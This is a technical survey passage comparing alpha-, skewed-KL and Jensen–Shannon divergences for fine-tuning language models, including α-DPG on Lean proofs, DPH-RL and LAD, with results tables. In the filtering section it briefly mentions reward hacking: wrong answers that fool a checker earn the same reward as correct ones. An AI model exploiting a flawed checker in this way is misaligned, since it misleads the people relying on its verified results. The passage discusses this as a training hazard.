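In the f-DPG experiments, forward KL trained poorly when all the samples came from the current model, and reverse KL couldn't be used with filtered targets. Alpha-divergences lie between the two. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues use them to train a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Their method, α-DPG, is f-DPG with an alpha-divergence and a filtered target. Their alpha is 0 at forward KL and 1 at reverse KL, the opposite of the f-DPO scale.

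### Why reverse KL can't reach the filtered target

The filtered target p gives each correct answer a probability of π_ref(y)/Z, where Z is the reference policy's chance of solving the problem, and gives every incorrect answer zero. For any policy q that is always correct, Dymetman shows that

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖p) + log(1/Z).

The right-hand side is smallest when q = p, so the target is the always-correct policy closest to the reference. On a problem that the reference solves 10% of the time, the target is 2.3 nats away from the reference.

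Reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty approaches this target, p, only indirectly, through the reward-tilted target. As β shrinks to zero, KL(p‖tilted) goes to zero, but KL(tilted‖p) stays infinite at every β above zero, because the tilted target gives incorrect answers some probability and p gives them none. Every language model also gives incorrect answers some probability, so its reverse KL to p is infinite, and training can't use that divergence to compare models.

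Making β very small doesn't solve the problem. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their reference proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single correct answer 88% of the time. Their total variation distances from the filtered target are 0.07 and 0.54. Yet when β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the penalized objective, because its five extra percentage points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL penalty. The filtered target would score higher than both, but a language model may be unable to represent it, whereas it can easily memorize one correct answer.

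The collapse also depends on the path of training. In the three-token example, when the policy class contained the target, starting from a solution at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

For α below 1, the alpha-divergence to p is finite. Kruszewski and colleagues split it into two parts. If v is the probability that the model is correct, and π_c is the model's distribution over correct answers alone, then

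D_α(π, p) = (1 − v^α)/(α(1 − α)) + v^α · D_α(π_c, p).

The first term penalizes incorrect answers, and the second penalizes getting the proportions of correct answers wrong. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite, so accuracy comes to dominate. The next table gives the paper's example, in which the target is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the middle answer is incorrect.

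| Model's probabilities | Forward KL (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

Under forward KL, the first model is closest to the target even though it is wrong a third of the time. At α = 0.99, it is by far the furthest from the target, and the other two are almost equally close, although one of them has nearly stopped producing one of the correct answers.

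Filtering does not remove wrong answers that fool the checker. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking, notes that these answers earn the same reward as correct ones, so their odds relative to correct answers stay the same. A formal proof checker is hard to fool, so theorem proving suits the method well.

### The pseudo-reward

Putting the alpha-divergence into the f-DPG gradient gives the pseudo-reward

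((p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

α-DPG drops the constant factor 1/(1 − α) and caps the rest at M = 10:

min((p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10).

Every incorrect answer gets a pseudo-reward of −1. A correct answer gets a higher pseudo-reward the further the model's probability for it is below the target's. The baseline for each answer is the average pseudo-reward of the other answers to the same problem.

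At α = 0 and without the cap, this is p/π − 1, the forward KL pseudo-reward. As α approaches 1, the exponent in (p/π)^(1−α) goes to zero, so the term approaches 1 for every correct answer and stays 0 for every incorrect one. At α = 0.999, a correct answer with a hundredth of its target probability gets only 0.005 more than one at its target probability. In this limit, the method becomes REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, with no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

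Early in training, alpha mainly changes how much weight each problem gets. At the start, p/π is 1/Z for every correct answer, so the gap between correct and incorrect pseudo-rewards is (1/Z)^(1−α). With an exact Z and no cap, the gap at α = 0 is 50 times larger for a problem the model solves 1% of the time than for one it solves half the time. At α = 0.25 it is 19 times larger, and under REINFORCE it is the same for both problems. A low alpha could therefore improve coverage partly by putting more weight on hard problems, apart from any mass-covering effect.

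Kruszewski and colleagues report that training without the cap is unstable when α is 0.5 or below, where the pseudo-reward is nearly as noisy as forward KL's. Their α = 0 run isn't pure forward KL, because the cap gives every ratio above 11 the same pseudo-reward.

They estimate Z from four answers per problem, and using 128 reference samples instead brought no clear advantage. The small sample may itself impose a tighter cap on p/π. If the four answers used to estimate Z also receive the pseudo-rewards, p/π can't exceed 4, because none of four nonnegative numbers can exceed four times their average. A problem solved 1% of the time and one solved 25% of the time then can't be told apart when exactly one of the four answers is right.

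### Results in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A user can generate many attempts and keep any that pass, so coverage (pass@256) matters as well as precision (pass@1).

Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Lean code. They took 10,000 problems known to be solvable, set aside 200 for testing, and trained for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. They tried 13 values of alpha. The baselines included GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same problem, and GPG, a related policy gradient method. The rank bonus gives extra credit to unlikely correct proofs, and pass@k training rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds.

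| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic entropy | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 2.04 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 1.60 | 2.59 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 | 2.54 |
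| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 1.61 | 2.54 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| GRPO with rank bonus | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 | 3.23 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2.84 | 4.27 |

Setting α = 0.25 gave the best coverage and also raised pass@1 by almost seven points. At α = 0.995 and above, α-DPG matched the precision of the reinforcement learning methods but lost nearly as much coverage.

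Each of the 200 problems is worth half a point of coverage, so small differences mean little. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97, a nearly identical setting, lowered pass@256 from 86.0% to 81.5%, or nine problems. The α = 0.25 run solved only four more problems than the starting model. The gap between low and high α is much more reliable. Every run with α at 0.9 or below solved at least 172 problems, and every run at 0.97 or above solved at most 167.

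The results show less clearly that changing the divergence works better than strengthening the usual penalty. GRPO with β = 0.1 came within three problems and 1.3 points of α = 0.25. Kruszewski and colleagues tested plain GRPO only at β = 0 and 0.1, and values in between might have given a similar range of trade-offs. The rank bonus also did about as well as α = 0.9. α-DPG had 13 runs that could achieve the best trade-off between precision and coverage, while most baselines had one.

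Some problems that the starting model could solve became unsolvable within 256 attempts. GRPO without a KL penalty must have lost at least 11, since its total fell from 173 to 162. Both that method and α-DPG with α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy but made others unsolvable. Training with α = 0.25, or with GRPO at β = 0.1, improved fewer problems and made only three unsolvable. The α = 0.25 model must also have solved seven new ones, because its total rose by four. That net gain could be due to chance, since ten coin flips would split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. A model may also still be able to solve a problem counted as unsolvable, because one that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail in all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

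Kruszewski and colleagues also measured the variety of tactics and premises in the models' proofs. A *tactic* is a command that turns a proof goal into simpler ones, and a *premise* is an earlier result that the proof uses, such as the commutative law of multiplication. The starting model's premise entropy is equivalent to using about 63 premises equally often for each problem. The equivalent number is 48 for α-DPG with α = 0.25 and 13 for GRPO without a KL penalty. Models with more variety generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. The counts cover all 256 attempts, so some of the variety may come from failed proofs.

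On one problem chosen for closer study, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times out of 16. The proofs from every model, including those trained with α-DPG, were already likely under the starting model. This fits the idea that training filters what a model can already do, though one problem is weak evidence.

All 13 runs had the same target, so their differences must come from the training path or from what the model can represent. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest separating these causes by raising alpha during training. If the final model is more diverse than one trained at a high alpha throughout, the path matters. They left this experiment for later. They tested α-DPG only on this model and task.

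### APO: changing alpha during training

Wang (2025), in *APO*, also moves from forward toward reverse KL as training proceeds, though for a different purpose: to find good answers first and concentrate on them later. Here forward KL is at α = 1 and reverse KL at α = 0. Each update has four steps:

1. Sample eight answers to a prompt and rescale their rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
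2. Build a target over the eight answers by exponentiating the rescaled rewards and dividing by their sum.
3. Build the model's distribution over the same answers from the ratios π/π_old, each raised to the power 1/0.8, where π_old is the policy that generated them.
4. Minimize the alpha-divergence between the two distributions.

Because π_old is a recent copy of the model, nothing in this procedure ties the final model to a frozen reference policy. The schedule sets

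α = 0.9 − 0.55 · (confidence) · (improvement).

The confidence and improvement factors both lie between 0 and 1. Confidence is high when the model's distribution over the eight answers has low entropy, and improvement is positive only when the average reward is above its recent level. If the model is confident but has stopped improving, alpha returns to 0.9.

Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems of medium difficulty with right-or-wrong rewards. The schedule, a fixed alpha of 0.6, and a third version that adjusts alpha to keep about half the samples influential all reached an average reward of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. So did GSPO (a variant of GRPO) and a forward KL method. Wang concludes that the divergence had limited impact on this task. Values of alpha below about 0.3 made entropy collapse without clearly raising the reward. The comparison uses average training reward, which doesn't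 measure how much variety each schedule kept.

The printed algorithm may explain why the results are so close. It resets π_old to the current model before every update, so all eight ratios equal 1 when the loss is calculated. The model's distribution over the answers is then uniform, so confidence is zero and alpha stays at 0.9.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a fixed alpha wouldn't make much difference under this algorithm either. All correct answers to a prompt share one target probability, and all incorrect answers share another, so changing alpha changes only the size of that prompt's gradient, not its direction. The schedule could work as intended if the model took several steps on each batch.

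### Skewed KL

Mixing one distribution with the other before comparing them also tames the extremes of KL. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DistiLLM*, use this for distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Let p be the teacher, π the student and s the share mixed in (which papers often call alpha):

- **Skew KL:** KL(p‖s·p + (1 − s)·π)
- **Skew reverse KL:** KL(π‖(1 − s)·p + s·π)

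In skew KL, the mixture is at least s·p everywhere, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/s and the divergence is at most log(1/s). At s = 0.1, these limits are 10 and 2.3 nats. If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 10% and the student assigns it one in a million, the ordinary ratio p/π is 100,000, while the skewed ratio is just under 10. The same limits hold for skew reverse KL.

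Mixing would also make reverse KL to a filtered target finite. Each incorrect answer has a ratio of exactly 1/s, so incorrect answers add log(1/s) times their total probability to the divergence. At s = 0.1, errors add 0.23 nats for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

With s = ½, the average of the two skewed divergences is the textbook Jensen–Shannon divergence. The generalized version with weight b is

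b · (skew KL with s = b) + (1 − b) · (skew reverse KL with s = 1 − b).

Ko and colleagues object that this ties the two shares together. If one direction mixes in 10%, the other mixes in 90%, which makes the two distributions compared in the second direction almost identical. In their experiments, s = 0.1 worked best for each skewed divergence used separately. More mixing reduces noise from small samples but weakens the gradient.

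Later distillation methods use both forms. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies skew KL after teacher-written text and skew reverse KL after student-written text. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) uses skew reverse KL in selective distillation. *AMiD* (2025) replaces the plain average with a broader family of teacher–student mixtures.

*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the limit of log(1/s) covers an entire response when whole responses are mixed, but applies separately to each token when token probabilities are mixed. At s = 0.1, a 1,000-token response can therefore add at most 2.3 nats with whole-response mixing and about 2,300 with token-level mixing. With whole-response mixing, if the text so far is much more likely under the student than under the teacher, the mixture becomes almost the same as the student and the training signal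 fades.

In preference tuning, the two skewed divergences would behave differently as penalties toward the reference policy. Both are f-divergences, because the mixture's ratio depends only on u. Skew KL has the generator −log(s + (1 − s)u), whose slope at zero is finite (−9 at s = 0.1), so it gives no DPO-style loss under the exact condition of Pipano and colleagues. Skew reverse KL does give one, because its slope falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. But its marginal penalty has an upper limit, which is about 1.4β above its value at u = 1 when s = 0.1. Mixing therefore removes ordinary reverse KL's main protection against rare responses that a reward model overrates.

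### Alpha losses on tokens

Alpha-divergences also appear in supervised training, where the data give one correct next token x. If α = 1 is forward KL, the gradient of the alpha-divergence to this single-token target is, up to a constant, the usual log-likelihood gradient multiplied by π(x)^(1−α), where π(x) is the model's probability of x. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) analyzes a loss of this kind called GOLD, which multiplies the gradient by the square root of π(x) and so corresponds to α = 0.5. A token with a probability of 1% gets a tenth of its usual weight. Training therefore focuses on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, which favours precision over coverage.

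Verine and colleagues propose losses that favour coverage instead. They argue that raising the sampling temperature can't replace such training, because beyond some point it moves probability mostly to unacceptable tokens. Lowering the temperature of a model trained for coverage is more promising. Kruszewski and colleagues sampled only at temperature 1, so their α = 0.25 model might match GRPO's precision at a lower temperature.

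*Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a similar loss for models that fill in many masked tokens at once. Because the loss gives little weight to examples with low probability under the model, training starts from a pretrained model.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that a student trained to convergence with forward KL has an average entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining KL(teacher‖student). Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but can raise it when the teacher is too hard to imitate. They attribute the low entropy of students trained on their own text to the reverse KL loss on each token rather than to the source of the text. This supports the view that the divergence itself can reduce diversity, though the evidence comes from imitating a teacher rather than learning from a checker. The effect disappears when the student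 starts close to the teacher and can match it.

*O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets alpha separately for each token. It compares the most likely next tokens under the student and the teacher, and moves toward forward KL when the two lists overlap little and toward reverse KL when they overlap a lot. It improved the average score on seven benchmarks by up to 5.29 points over standard distillation on the student's own text. But it also trains on only the first 20% of each response and changes which tokens enter the divergence, so the gain can't be credited to alpha alone.

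## DPH-RL: forward KL and Jensen–Shannon in reinforcement learning on verified answers

α-DPG trains toward an explicit target. Li and colleagues instead keep ordinary reinforcement learning on verified answers and add a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, in a method they call DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL).

DPH-RL is meant to stop reinforcement learning from erasing what a model could already do. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to write database queries raised its accuracy from 42.4% to 58.5% but lowered its pass@16 from 75.0% to 67.7%. The model also got worse at mathematics, which was not part of the training. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with none, solved only about 85% of the problems that the starting model could solve.

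With right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy under reverse KL keeps correct answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model. Any variety lost among them must be lost in training or because of what the model can represent, so the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL, which Li and colleagues blame, can't fully explain the loss.

### Separate losses for mastered and unmastered prompts

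DPH-RL works in four steps:

1. Before training, the initial model answers every prompt eight times.
2. Prompts that it gets right at least six times (seven for the Qwen model) form a "near-perfect" set. The others form an "exploration" set.
3. The initial model answers each near-perfect prompt once more. If the answer is correct, it goes into storage. If not, the prompt leaves the set.
4. During training, exploration prompts get the usual clipped policy gradient loss, with no penalty. Near-perfect prompts get no reward, only the divergence computed on the stored answer and multiplied by β.

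Each training step used 2,048 new answers to exploration prompts and 256 stored ones.

DPH-RL therefore never applies the reward and the penalty to the same prompt, although Li and colleagues introduce the method with the standard objective of reward minus penalty. The closed-form policies balance reward against penalty, so they do not describe DPH-RL. The two losses affect each other only because they train the same parameters.

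With forward KL, the loss on a stored answer is −log π plus a constant, so minimizing it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's own correct answers. Li and colleagues describe this as a form of experience replay, in which the model keeps training on old answers while it learns new ones. The Jensen–Shannon loss requires the ratio u, but the initial model's probability of a stored answer is fixed, so a developer can compute that probability once and save it. Neither version requires running a reference model during training.

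Step 3 keeps only correct answers, so the forward KL loss pulls the model toward the filtered target from the Lean experiments rather than the full reference policy. The difference is small on prompts that the initial model nearly always gets right.

With one stored answer per prompt, the exact form of the generator matters. The loss f(u) pushes the log-probability of a stored answer upward with strength −u f′(u):

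| Penalty | u = 1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, −log u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha, α = 0.8 (near forward KL) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Alpha, α = 0.2 (near reverse KL) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Jensen–Shannon (textbook version) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Forward KL keeps reinforcing a stored answer even after it has become likelier than it was at the start (u > 1). At u = 1, these updates cancel when averaged over everything the reference policy might produce, but not for a single stored answer. The other losses stop reinforcing an answer at u = 1, but they also weaken when it has become very unlikely, which is when rehearsal would help most. If u is computed over the whole answer, it falls to 0.01 for a 200-token answer once each token becomes about 2.3% less likely.

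Li and colleagues used β = 0.2 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.01 for the other divergences. With those weights, the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon penalty is twice as large as that of forward KL at u = 0.5 and 0.4 times as large at u = 0.01.

### Results in and out of domain

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. They tested it on BIRD, on Spider (similar questions about other databases) and on six sets of mathematics problems. The baselines were GRPO and its refinement DAPO, both without a penalty, and a run with the usual reverse KL penalty at β = 0.01. "Greedy" accuracy is measured by always choosing the most likely next token, and is used in place of pass@1. The mathematics column averages pass@k, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the set.

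| Model | BIRD greedy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

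On the training task, the reverse KL run matched forward KL almost exactly, and every trained model in the table had a lower pass@16 than the starting model. The methods differed much more out of domain, where reverse KL lost 12 points on mathematics, more than the runs without any penalty, and both versions of DPH-RL lost almost nothing. Li and colleagues trained each method three times and kept the run with the best pass@16 on BIRD, so the BIRD scores are somewhat optimistic for every method.

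The method also worked on OmniSQL-32B, a larger model specialized in database queries. Jensen–Shannon raised its pass@16 on BIRD from 79.8% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.8%. Forgetting was much milder at this size, with GRPO losing only 1.2 points of pass@16 on Spider.

Results were less clear when the models were trained on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k was 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon. Forward KL solved 22 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 and GRPO solved 17, which accounts for 2.4 points of forward KL's 2.7-point lead over GRPO. The Llama model barely improved at mathematics with any method, but its average pass@k fell by less than a point with DPH-RL, compared with 3.3 points with GRPO and 5.4 with reverse KL.

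Li and colleagues measured variety directly in a small experiment. They built a model that answered database questions in five distinct styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers per question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers were in a single style, whereas forward KL preserved much more of the mix. Unless the styles differed in accuracy, the best policy under either penalty would have kept the mix, so the loss of variety looks like another failure of training rather than of the objective.

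### Separating the divergence from the rehearsal

The reverse KL baseline differs from DPH-RL in more than its divergence. It applies the penalty to every prompt, computes it on the model's own new answers, and keeps training for reward on prompts the model has already mastered. The alpha-divergence runs are a cleaner comparison for forward KL because they use the same stored answers and the same split of prompts.

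| Setting | BIRD pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, usual set-up | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Stored answers, α = 0.2 | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Stored answers, α = 0.5 | 69.8% | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| Stored answers, α = 0.8 | 70.4% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| Stored answers, forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Results on both database tasks improve steadily as the divergence moves toward forward KL. On mathematics, α = 0.2, which is close to reverse KL, already gives about three-quarters of forward KL's advantage over the reverse KL baseline. The set-up seems to matter more than the divergence for protecting unrelated skills. The gains along the α scale may partly reflect a stronger penalty, since all the runs used β = 0.01 and the push on nearly lost answers grows toward forward KL.

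Taking mastered prompts out of the reward loss helps by itself on Spider. Jensen–Shannon at β = 0.01, where the penalty is almost too weak to matter, reached 80.8% pass@16, compared with 76.7% for DAPO. Raising β to 0.2 added another 3.3 points. On BIRD, the weak penalty gave no advantage over DAPO (68.1% against 69.0%), but the stronger one added 4.3 points.

Li and colleagues also varied how reliably the initial model had to solve a prompt before the prompt counted as near-perfect, using Jensen–Shannon throughout.

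| Threshold | Near-perfect prompts | BIRD greedy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 correct | 692 | 61.4% | 73.5% | 87.2% |
| 6 of 8 correct | 2,248 | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| 5 of 8 correct | 3,175 | 60.2% | 74.0% | 88.9% |
| Every prompt in both sets | 8,958 | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

The run in the last row, where every prompt gets both reward and rehearsal, is the only one to beat the starting model's pass@16 on BIRD, but its greedy accuracy is lower than GRPO's. So enough rehearsal also increases coverage but reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues recommend the 8-of-8 threshold and stress that it uses only 8% of the prompts. However, they stored all eight answers to each of these prompts, for a total of 5,536, more than twice as many as at the 6-of-8 threshold.

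The DPH-RL paper compares the Jensen–Shannon loss with a fuller version that also penalizes the model's new answers to exploration prompts, which requires keeping a reference model running. In both greedy accuracy and pass@16, the fuller version scored about the same on BIRD and 2.6 points higher on Spider.

The comparison with reverse KL was limited. Li and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the model no longer outperformed DAPO on BIRD above 0.02. In the Lean experiments, GRPO with a much stronger reverse KL penalty (β = 0.1) preserved coverage but lowered pass@1. The experiments don't include a reverse KL loss on the same stored answers, which would have been the most direct test of the divergence.

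### A bound on strategy collapse

The theorem by Huang and colleagues about strategies, groups of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, also bears on DPH-RL. For forward KL, the proof treats each strategy i as one option with reward R_i and bounds the probability left outside the best one in three steps:

1. By the closed form, the best policy gives strategy i a share of β times its reference share, divided by λ − R_i, where λ is above the highest reward.
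2. If the best strategy leads the second-best by Δ, then λ − R_i is more than Δ for every strategy except the best.
3. Adding up those shares gives at most β(1 − ν_ref)/Δ, where ν_ref is the best strategy's share under the reference policy.

With ν_ref = 10% and β = 0.1, at most 18% of the probability stays outside the best strategy when Δ = 0.5, and at most 1.8% when Δ = 5. A large enough gap therefore causes collapse under forward KL too, though more slowly than under reverse KL. If the other strategies are tied, reverse KL leaves them 5.7% at the smaller gap and practically nothing at the larger one.

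In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy often rose and then dropped abruptly. This happened under GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and under GRPO with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. To detect the drop early, they measured how closely the gradients of different sampled answers align. This measure rose above its normal range before accuracy fell.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model briefly describes four possible solution methods for each problem, and the model being trained attempts the problem with each one. A regularizer then compares how much the probability of each method's correct answers has risen since the start of training. It holds back methods that are gaining faster than the others and boosts those that lag.

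The regularizer is zero when each method's correct answers have become more likely by the same factor on average. The filtered target has this property, and so does the best policy under any of the standard f-divergence penalties when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Mesh Learning encourages much the same balance between methods as those penalties do, but with a direct signal for each method.

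These are the average accuracies over four attempts for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with KL | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% |
| GRPO with Jensen–Shannon | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.8% | 44.8% |
| GRPO with method descriptions | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

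The descriptions alone did not help, so the regularizer appears essential, although no run tested the regularizer without the descriptions. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was an exception to the pattern of collapse. Huang and colleagues explain that a model with only one strategy can still do well when there are four possible answers.

None of the language-model baselines in these comparisons uses forward KL, so the bound on forward KL remains theoretical. The Jensen–Shannon baseline tests DPH-RL only if it includes the split between mastered and unmastered prompts, because applying the penalty to every prompt, as in the theorem, is a different method.

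### Equal rewards for correct answers

The bound depends on a gap in the reward R between strategies. In the theorem, R is a strategy's average advantage after clipping and other corrections, not the checker's reward, which is the same for every correct answer in DPH-RL's setting. Huang and colleagues treat R as constant over a short stretch of training and argue that two strategies will almost never have exactly the same value.

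The theorem is weak when strategies are equally reliable. Unless Δ is larger than β(1 − ν_ref), the bound is above 1 and so excludes nothing, and the proof does not establish a minimum size for the gap. The paper's formula for GRPO without clipping also gives all correct answers to a prompt the same expected advantage, so two strategies with the same success rate have exactly the same expected advantage.

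The argument is stronger when success rates differ. Suppose the reference policy uses two methods equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. With a gap of about 0.3 and β = 0.01, forward KL leaves the weaker method a probability of at most 1.7%. Making the weaker method this rare raises pass@1 but may lower pass@k if it solves problems the stronger method can't. This calculation assumes the model can only choose between whole methods. If the model could predict which attempts would succeed, it would keep the correct answers from both.

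DPH-RL also falls outside the theorem because it applies the penalty only to near-perfect prompts and the reward only to exploration prompts. On near-perfect prompts, no reward gap favours moving away from the stored answers. Exploration prompts correspond to β = 0, where even a tiny reward gap would favour complete concentration. The only protection against this is whatever carries over from rehearsal on the near-perfect prompts.

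Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain how a policy can collapse onto one correct answer even when all correct answers earn the same reward. Without a penalty, the reward does not depend on how probability is divided among correct answers. But a correct answer that is already more likely is sampled more often, gets more updates and becomes more likely still. In their simplified analysis of GRPO, the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities grows at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities. In a small test environment, chance differences in sampling led the policy to settle on one correct answer even when all of them started out equally likely.

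This mechanism suggests why stored answers help. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer whose probability has dropped to 1% appears in only about 15% of groups, and the model gets no positive signal for it in the others. Training on a stored answer pushes its probability up whenever its prompt comes up, whether or not the current model would produce it. Reverse KL lacks this effect because it is estimated from the model's own samples.

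### LAD: matching the distribution of advantages

*LAD* modifies the reward-driven update itself. Maximizing the average advantage A (reward relative to what was expected) under a reverse KL penalty toward π_old, the recent copy of the model that generated the answers, gives a best policy proportional to π_old · exp(A/β). LAD trains toward this policy with any chosen f-divergence. To avoid the intractable normalizers, it minimizes

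average of w · f((π/π_old)/w) over answers drawn from π_old, where w = exp(A/β).

For strictly convex f, the minimum over all policies is still the intended target, because the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 makes (π/π_old)/w the same for every answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps pushing up the probability of every answer with a positive advantage until clipping stops it, whereas in LAD the push weakens as an answer's π/π_old approaches w. With the textbook Jensen–Shannon divergence, β = 1 and A = 1, the push starts at 0.31 and reaches zero when the answer is 2.7 times as likely as before.

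All correct answers to a prompt have the same advantage, so the target preserves their proportions under the previous policy, as Lochab and colleagues note, but not their proportions under the initial model. LAD can slow the drift toward a few answers, but unlike rehearsal, it has no stored answers from which to restore one that has already disappeared.

The training path affected the result in a test with 50 options whose advantages formed three peaks. GRPO with a KL penalty had the same theoretical optimum as LAD, but it ended up on a single option, while LAD recovered all three peaks.

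On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.1% accuracy with LAD and 37.3% with either GRPO or FlowRL, a related method that matches a distribution based on rewards. LAD's average pass@32 was 65.8%, 2.6 points above FlowRL's. On AIME problems, the share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.35 for LAD and 0.23 for GRPO, and GPT-4 rated LAD's solutions as more varied in their logic (2.58 against 2.04). Results on code were mixed. On LiveCodeBench, LAD was only slightly ahead of GRPO in accuracy (33.5% against 32.5%) and pass@16 (52.0% against 51.3%), but on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces it earned a rating of 1534, compared with 1355 for GRPO. All these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

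The mathematics experiments also compared six divergences. Total variation, Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon did better on average than the two KL directions and their sum. This may be because the three better divergences are bounded and the other three are not. Go and colleagues had found that forward KL's extreme values make its gradient noisy. *LAD* instead attributes their advantage to being "strict" divergences that force an exact match, which is less plausible because KL is also zero only when two distributions are identical.

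## Penalties on whole responses and penalties on tokens: FRPO

A language model writes one token at a time, so a developer can penalize changes in the probability of the whole response or in the next-token probabilities at each position. The two penalties give the same total with KL but differ with Jensen–Shannon or total variation, although papers often use one name for both.

### KL splits into tokens, and most other divergences do not

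Take a response of two tokens, a and then b. Its probability is π(a) · π(b|a), so its log-ratio is a sum:

log u = log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + log(π(b|a)/π_ref(b|a)).

Reverse KL is the average of log u over responses from π. For a two-token response, log u is the sum of one part for each token. The first part averages to the KL between the two first-token distributions. The second averages to the KL between the two second-token distributions, averaged over first tokens from π. Repeating this for longer responses gives the *chain rule*, by which the reverse KL between response distributions equals the sum of the token-level KLs, averaged over text from the tuned model. Forward KL splits in the same way, but the average is over text from the reference policy.

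The split works because a logarithm turns a product into a sum, and other generators lack this property. Suppose a response is 100 independent coin flips, where the reference policy gives heads a probability of 50% and the tuned model gives it 60%.

| Divergence | One token | Sum over 100 tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.020 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Forward KL | 0.020 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
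| Jensen–Shannon | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 10 | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | 4 | 49.5 |

Total variation over a whole response is at most 1, but the sum of its per-token values keeps growing with length. The Jensen–Shannon sum passes the whole-response limit of 1.39 after about 137 tokens. The chi-squared sum is instead smaller than the whole-response divergence, because small changes in the ratio compound across tokens.

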